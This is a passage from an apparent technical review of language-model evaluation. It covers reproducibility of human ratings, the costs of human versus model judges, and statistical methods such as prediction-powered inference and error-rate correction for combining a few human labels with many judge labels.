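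Models with open weights avoid this problem. Once a developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training, researchers can keep a copy that no company can alter or withdraw. To repeat an evaluation, they also need a record of the exact prompt, the temperature and the software. Keeping the code isn't always enough. In one of Belz's examples, a researcher ran the same essay-grading program with the same data and random seed in two software environments and got accuracy scores of 0.680 and 0.722, though that program was much simpler than a language model.

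Fixed weights also preserve a judge's faults, so a judge that scores too harshly or misses certain errors will do the same next year. Running an open model on someone else's platform makes its results harder to repeat, because the platform can change its software or stop offering the model.

### Using model judges to settle human disagreements

Two careful repeats of a human evaluation can contradict each other. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, asked whether model judges could show which repeat to believe. They used three evaluations from earlier ReproNLP exercises in which one repeat had matched the original study and the other had not.

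In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated one of the evaluations, which concerned explanations of fact-checking verdicts. They had three PhD students rank three explanations for each of 40 claims by how well each covered the important points. On average, the students ranked the explanations in the same order as in the original study, with the human-written ones first, followed by those from two models. In the other repeat of this evaluation, the human-written explanations came last.

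Huidrom and Belz gave the original raters' task to 12 panels of three or four language models. In all three evaluations, the panels broadly agreed with one another, with the original study and with the repeat that had matched it. On summaries of meetings, for example, the panels' scores had correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 with the original and the matching repeat, and close to zero with the other repeat. Huidrom and Belz conclude that the repeat the models agree with is more likely to be right.

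That conclusion depends on how independent the judges are. Suppose the two repeats are equally likely to be right, and a judge picks the correct one 80% of the time. If three independent judges all pick the first repeat, the odds in its favour are 0.8³ / 0.2³, or 64 to 1. If the three always make the same mistakes, they count as one judge and the odds are only 4 to 1. If they share a bias that would make them pick the first repeat either way, their agreement is no evidence that it is right.

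The 12 panels were far from independent, because Huidrom and Belz built them all from eight models. The nine panels that judged the meeting summaries drew on only six, so any two of them had at least two members in common. Some of their agreement therefore came from shared members, separately from the correlated errors found even between models from different companies.

The comparisons also involved very few systems. The fact-checking evaluation had three, so two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. The meeting evaluation had seven, but one was a set of human-written summaries that scored far above the rest. Without those summaries, the published scores give correlations of only 0.21 to 0.57 between the panels and the original study. The judges mostly confirmed that the human summaries were best, and agreed much less with the original ranking of the other six systems.

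The judges may still have agreed with the right repeat. In the dissenting repeat of the meeting evaluation, two of the systems scored above the human summaries, and the results had almost no relationship to anyone else's. Huidrom and Belz suspect a data-processing error, since even an unusual group of raters would probably have agreed with the others a little. Checking the original labels could confirm this directly. A third human panel or a few outputs with known faults would also help.

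Belz and colleagues used the same method in 2025 on three more disputed experiments. In two, the models' results agreed with the original ranking. In the third, on rewritten sentences, their results fell between the original and the repeat, so they couldn't settle the dispute. Belz and colleagues also caution that when the models' results disagree with a repeat, the repeat may have been carried out well but happened to have unusual raters.

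### Practices that help

ReproHum's laboratories record each experiment on a standard datasheet, including who the raters were, what they saw and how many of them judged each item. A completed datasheet supplies much of the information that was missing from the papers ReproHum first examined. This makes it possible to repeat an experiment, but the results may still differ. In several ReproNLP experiments, laboratories that had detailed information still got very different scores.

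Conference checklists for researchers have had less effect. Mei and colleagues point out that reviewers rarely check the answers. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) identified 22 recurring concerns in 257 papers about evaluation and found that institutions' checklists also leave out many of them.

Pre-registration makes it harder to hide a failed prediction. Besides the prediction about agreement, Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for severity would change which judges ranked highest, and found no reliable effect. But pre-registration doesn't prevent a badly designed comparison. One planned test suggested that judges let their overall impression of an essay affect their separate marks for things like grammar more than trained raters do. When Sunkavalli later compared judges and people on the same essays, the result reversed. Sunkavalli acknowledges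 that a different first result might not have prompted this extra check.

Releasing each rater's labels has helped several teams. With the original labels, Loakman and Lin could recalculate the first study's results for only the 40 claims that their own raters had seen. Plátek and colleagues could run both the faulty script and the corrected one on the original data. Labels are most useful when they are released with the script that processes them. The script for the fact-checking study was missing, and two teams that tried to reconstruct it got different scores from the same ratings. The team that repeated the study of rewritten sentences had only a published bar chart of the original results, so they had to estimate the scores by counting pixels.

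Sunkavalli recommends recording a model judge's exact version and regularly rescoring a fixed set of essays. In tests on the audit's own data, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, a drop of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

Researchers can also use human scores for those essays to correct for a change of version. With 100 human-scored essays, the false drop of 133 points between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 disappeared on average, and 95% of corrections came within about 13 points of the right value. The correction works for averages but less well for individual students. After a similar adjustment, Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges, still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600.

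## What grading costs and how human and model labels can be combined

Sunkavalli needed only 100 human-scored essays to correct a judge's average score after a version change. If a small sample were always enough, developers could have a model grade nearly everything and pay people to grade the rest. The savings depend on the cost of a human label and how well the judge predicts that label.

### What a human panel costs

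A rough budget for a panel is

cost = raters × (recruitment + training) + outputs × ratings per output × time per rating × pay + quality checks.

Expert recruitment can be slow. The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Patwardhan and colleagues accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Quality checks usually add less than recruitment does. If one comparison in 20 is a test item with a known answer, the cost of grading rises by about 5%.

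The largest cost is usually the time graders spend reading. Experts took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a given GDPval task. At the median US wage for each occupation, that time was worth $86, or about $47 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues think this probably understates the market price of such experienced people. At $47 an hour, each 1.9-minute comparison in *JudgmentBench* would cost about $1.50. A three-minute comparison by a crowdworker, assuming pay of $15 an hour, would cost 75 cents plus the recruitment site's fee. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses an illustrative price of $5 per judgement and $50,000 per round of evaluation, which implies 10,000 judgements per round.

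GDPval's public set has 220 tasks. With three attempts per task and three experts grading each attempt, grading one model takes 1,980 comparisons. At an hour each, that is nearly a working year and about $94,000 in wages. If every comparison took as long as a first review, the cost would be about $170,000. Grading seven models separately would take 13,860 comparisons.

The actual total was probably lower, because experts could rank several pieces of work together. Suppose an expert needs 30 minutes to read the request and its files, and 20 minutes for each piece of work. Comparing one model's work with the professional's takes 70 minutes. Ranking three models' work alongside the professional's takes 110 minutes and gives three such comparisons, or about 37 minutes each.

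Recruitment costs don't shrink in proportion to the number of labels. GDPval covers 44 occupations, so assigning three graders to each attempt requires at least 132 people if they grade only in their own field. If screening and training took three hours per person, that would add 396 hours to the 1,980 hours of grading. Halving the number of comparisons would then cut total hours by about 42%.

Repeated ratings are a poor use of money if new tasks are free. For n tasks with k ratings each, the variance of the average score is

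(variance between tasks + variance between raters / k) / n.

If scores vary as much between tasks as between ratings of the same task, the average score from 660 tasks with one rating each has half the variance of the average from 220 tasks with three ratings each. But each new GDPval task also needs a professional's version to compare with the model's, which takes an average of $361 worth of work. At $86 per rating, the budget for the 220 tasks with three ratings each would pay for only about 305 tasks with one rating each, and the variance would be about 8% higher. Repeated ratings are therefore reasonable when tasks are expensive to create.

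A panel's results also become outdated when developers release new models. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions in Europe, describes how organisers gradually lose access to the original experts, so adding a newer model can mean repeating the whole study.

### What a model judge costs

Even early model judges were cheap compared with human graders. *JudgeLM* (2023) spent about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements from GPT-4, or 4 cents each. Equally capable models now cost far less to run, although judges that reason at length or read many files use more computation per verdict.

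GDPval gives a rough price for an LLM judge on long professional tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues found that a professional's work cost 474 times as much as GPT-5's, which puts GPT-5's cost at about 76 cents per task. If grading takes about as much computation as doing the task, 1,980 comparisons would cost around $1,500, less than 2% of the lower estimate for experts.

An LLM judge isn't a real substitute for human graders until someone has checked it, so its price should include validation. With three annotators, the alternative annotator test needs 150 to 300 human labels, which would cost roughly $7,000 to $26,000 at $47 to $86 each. Validation would cost several times as much as the judging, so further cuts in the price of models would save very little. Researchers may also have to repeat the validation for new tasks, new models or a new version of the judge.

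Human checking also dominates the cost when professionals use a model for their own work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that GPT-5's 474-fold cost advantage over an expert shrinks to 1.18-fold if the expert reviews the model's attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt isn't good enough.

### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

A judge can pass validation with a good agreement rate and still have a large error in its average score. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 85% agreement can score a model up to 15 points too high or too low. Since the error can differ between models, two models less than 30 points apart could be ranked in the wrong order. To guarantee the right order for models 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99% for each.

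A small human sample can measure this error and remove it:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled set.

For example, an LLM judge grades 10,000 outputs and passes 81% of them. A human panel and the judge then both grade another 200 outputs drawn at random from the same source.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| People pass | 128 | 8 |
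| People fail | 32 | 32 |

People passed 68% of the 200 outputs and the judge passed 80%, so the judge's pass rate was 12 points too high. Subtracting those 12 points from 81% gives a corrected estimate of 69%.

This method is unbiased however bad the judge is. Averaged over many random samples, the judge's average on the labelled set equals its average on the large set, so the two cancel and leave the human average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists with a few reliable measurements and many machine predictions, in fields such as astronomy and ecology. They also extended it to other statistics, such as medians and regression coefficients. The basic estimator is much older and is known to survey statisticians as the difference estimator.

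For an average, the 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (human − judge) / n + variance of judge / N),

where n is the number of labelled outputs and N the number that only the judge graded. In the example, the margin is ±6.0 points. The 200 human labels alone would give ±6.5, so the 10,000 judge labels have barely helped, even though the judge agrees with people on 80% of outputs.

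The guarantee depends on two conditions. The labelled outputs must be a random sample of the outputs under evaluation, so researchers can't choose only the interesting ones. The judge must also be independent of the labelled set. If researchers adjust the judge's prompt until its verdicts match those 200 labels, the judge will look more accurate on that set than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

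### How much each human label is worth

With a poor judge, the correction can be noisier than the human labels alone. A weight w avoids this by letting researchers rely on the judge only as much as it deserves:

estimate = human average + w × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labelled set).

A weight of 1 gives the estimator above, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The method in *PPI++* (2023) adapts automatically to the quality of the predictions.

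The best weight also shows how much a judge can save. With unlimited judge labels, the judge's average on the large set has no sampling error. If H is the human score and J the judge's score, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(H) − 2w × Cov(H, J) + w² × Var(J)) / n.

This is smallest when w = Cov(H, J) / Var(J). Substituting that weight gives

Var(H) × (1 − r²) / n,

where r is the correlation between human and judge scores. Without a judge, the variance would be Var(H) / n. The n human labels are therefore worth n / (1 − r²) labels, however many outputs the judge grades.

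| Correlation between judge and people | Worth of each human label |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.1 |
| 0.55 | 1.4 |
| 0.71 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 |

In the example, the correlation r is 0.51 and the best weight is about 0.6. The estimate becomes 68.6%, with a margin of ±5.6 points. Matching that margin with human labels alone would take about 270 of them instead of 200. A developer would need a correlation of about 0.95 to replace nine tenths of its human labels without losing precision.

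Noise in human ratings limits how closely a judge can correlate with them. On one rubric in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, two people's ratings had a correlation of 0.474. If their errors were independent, a judge that perfectly predicted the average opinion would correlate with one person's ratings at only 0.69, the square root of 0.474. Each human label combined with the judge's scores would then be worth at most 1.9 human labels used alone. Averaging several people's ratings raises that limit, but each label then costs more.

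Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) had already found small savings in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They combined human ratings with the automatic scores of the time, some of which counted words shared with a reference text. This cut the cost of evaluating summaries and answers to questions by only 7% to 13%, which implies correlations of roughly 0.26 to 0.36 between the ratings and the scores. They also proved that no unbiased estimator could do better with the same ratings and scores. They identified two bottlenecks, the automatic score and the instructions given to human raters, since clearer instructions can make ratings less noisy.

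Language models are much better judges than those scores were. But Dorner and colleagues report that, in studies applying the method to model judges, the gain was rarely above 50% and always below 100%, so the method never doubled the effective number of human labels.

### The limit for frontier models

Dorner and colleagues proved that this ceiling follows from the judge's accuracy. If a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, r² is at most 0.5, so even unlimited free judge labels can at most halve the number of human labels researchers need.

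Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge misgrades 10 of its answers. The judge agrees with the true labels 90% of the time whichever answers those are, but its usefulness depends on which ones it gets wrong.

| The judge's ten mistakes | Worth of each human label |
|---|---|
| It rejects ten correct answers | 1.8 |
| It rejects five correct answers and accepts five wrong ones | 1.2 |
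| It accepts all ten wrong answers | 1.0 |

In the best case, the judge rejects all ten bad answers but also ten good ones, so only half of its 20 rejections are right. In the worst case, it accepts every answer and its labels add no information. The factor approaches 2 only when failures are rare and the judge's only mistakes are rejections of good answers.

The result depends on several assumptions:

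- Each output is either acceptable or not, and the human label is correct.
- Researchers choose the outputs for human labelling at random.
- The estimator is unbiased and treats the judge as a black box, without modelling which kinds of question it gets wrong.
- The judge's agreement with the human labels is at least 50% but no higher than the graded model's score. This makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

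The last assumption often holds for frontier models, because a newly released model may be better than any judge available to grade it. A stronger judge raises the limit. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the graded model, the limit is 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could make each human label worth up to four.

Dorner and colleagues checked the theory on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the best possible factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model. Letting a judge report how likely an answer was to be correct consistently raised the factor, but it was still below two for the strongest models. The theorem doesn't depend on the age of the models tested, but they are now old, so the experiments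 can't show how large the gap usually is between today's judges and the models they grade.

Researchers may be able to get around the limit when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. They can also divide the outputs into groups and sample each group separately, but Dorner and colleagues found that the gain over ordinary grouped sampling was rarely more than twofold for frontier models.

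Correlated errors limit the value of adding more model judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used three sets of language questions, each question labelled by many people, and compared how the labels split among 32 models and among people. On the three sets, the 32 models came as close to the human split as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

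A panel of models that approximates three human opinions per item for very little money is still useful, but it doesn't improve beyond that point, whereas a larger human sample keeps getting closer to the full range of opinion. Some pairs of strong models were so similar that, in tests with five and seven judges, replacing one or two of them with weaker models slightly raised the accuracy of the majority vote and brought the panel's split closer to people's.

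### Correction by error rates

An older method, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect medical tests, starts from the judge's two error rates. Let the true acceptance rate be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a model's true accuracy is θ, then

reported rate = θ × true acceptance + (1 − θ) × false acceptance.

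Solving for θ gives

θ = (reported rate − false acceptance) / (true acceptance − false acceptance).

In the earlier example of two equally accurate models, the judge accepted 90% of model A's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, which gave A a score of 81%. The formula corrects this to (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 70%, A's true accuracy.

The correction must use the judge's error rates on the model being tested. The judge accepted only 20% of model B's wrong answers, and using that figure to correct A's reported score of 81% gives (0.81 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 87%. Applying A's error rates to B's reported score of 69% produces a larger error, giving (0.69 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 30%. A researcher who measured the judge's error rates on A and applied them to both models would put A at 70% and B at 30%, a gap of 40 points, when the uncorrected scores were only 12 points apart.

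*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to model judges. It points out that raw scores are usually too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones reports the right score only for a model with 75% accuracy. It also reports a true gap of 10 points between two models as 6 points, because the gap is multiplied by the difference between the two rates, 0.6.

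They also calculate confidence intervals that include uncertainty about the error rates, which can be large. The table shows the margins their formula gives for models A and B, with 200 randomly chosen human labels for each model and unlimited judge labels, alongside the margins for the human labels alone and for the weighted estimator.

| Method | Margin for A | Margin for B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 points | ±6.4 points |
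| Correction by error rates | ±17.0 points | ±6.6 points |
| Weighted combination | ±5.9 points | ±4.6 points |

For A, using the judge in this way is much worse than ignoring it. The formula divides by the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. That gap is only 0.30 for A, so small errors in the rates cause large errors in the estimate. Overstating the acceptance rate for correct answers by one point lowers the estimate by about 2.3 points. The method beats human labels alone when the judge is good. If the judge accepted 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, the margin would be ±3.4 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found the weighted estimator more efficient than this correction for yes-or-no verdicts.

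The main advantage of using the judge's error rates is that they can sometimes carry over to a different set of outputs. Suppose people labelled outputs from an easy test on which the model was right 90% of the time, and the researcher now wants the model's score on a harder test. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased as long as the judge's chance of accepting an answer depends only on whether the answer is correct. Estimators that add the average difference between human and judge labels can become biased in this situation. Researchers can also shorten the interval by labelling more of whichever kind of answer, correct or wrong, contributes most to the uncertainty.

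But a judge often finds one model's mistakes harder to spot than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when researchers reuse a judge's error rates across models to save on labels. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On biology, the difference between the rates at which the judge Mistral Large accepted right and wrong answers was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. Reusing one model's error rates for the other made the more accurate model appear worse, with high confidence. On mathematics, the judges' error rates differed less between the two models, and the estimates were more reliable.

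Fiedler recommends measuring and reporting the gap separately for each model. This removes much of the saving, because researchers need human labels for every model just to find out whether they can share the error rates. If the gap is small, switching estimators may not be enough, and all the estimates deserve more caution.

### Judges with bounded error rates

With very few human labels, a judge's measured error rates can be far from the true ones. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model fails, for instance by writing something unsafe, and reduce the effect of this problem by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range.

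1. People and the judge both label a small set of outputs, and the judge alone labels a much larger one.
2. The researchers use the small set to calculate a range for the share of failures that the judge flags, and another for the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. By default, each range has a 75% probability of containing the true value. If the judge flagged 18 of 20 failures, the first range would run from about 78% to 94%.
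3. A computer searches for the failure rate and the two judge rates that make all the observed labels most probable, without letting the judge's rates leave their ranges.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best similar methods. A second version, which sorts outputs by the judge's confidence and sets separate ranges for each group, reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. A 30% reduction is roughly equivalent to having 40% more human labels, which is useful but doesn't change the scale of the budget.

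The method can be more accurate than an unbiased estimator because it trades a small bias for less random error. If the ranges are wrong and researchers keep them fixed, labeling more outputs won't remove this bias, and with enough labels an unbiased method becomes more accurate. Errors in the false alarm rate matter most when failures are rare. If a model fails on 2% of outputs, misjudging the false alarm rate by one percentage point shifts the estimate by about one percentage point, which is half the true failure rate.

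### Errors in the human labels

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth, so they reproduce any blind spot in those labels. Suppose only 60% of the 10,000 outputs in the earlier example are acceptable, but the panel passes another 8% that contain false citations because nobody checks the citations. The weighted estimate was 68.6% ± 5.6 points, so its interval, 63.0% to 74.2%, excludes the true value of 60%. More labels from the same panel would only narrow the interval around 68%. A judge that did check the citations would appear too strict, and the correction would remove the effect of the false citations it found.

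It can therefore be better to buy fewer labels and give each rater more time. If a quick label takes 10 minutes and a careful one, with the citations checked, takes an hour, a panel could produce either 200 quick labels or 33 careful ones in 33 hours. The typical error would be similar, at 8.7 points for the quick labels and 8.5 for the careful ones. But the quick labels' error is mostly bias, which more labels don't reduce, while the careful labels' error is all chance. With 100 hours, the error would fall to 4.9 points for the careful labels but only to about 8.2 for the quick ones.

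Researchers can also combine different kinds of human label. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to any cheap but biased evaluator, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. A developer could therefore replace the judge in the weighted estimator with a quick panel and use specialists' careful labels to correct it. The same limit would apply, so if the panel was less accurate than the model under test, it could at most halve the number of specialist labels needed for the same precision.
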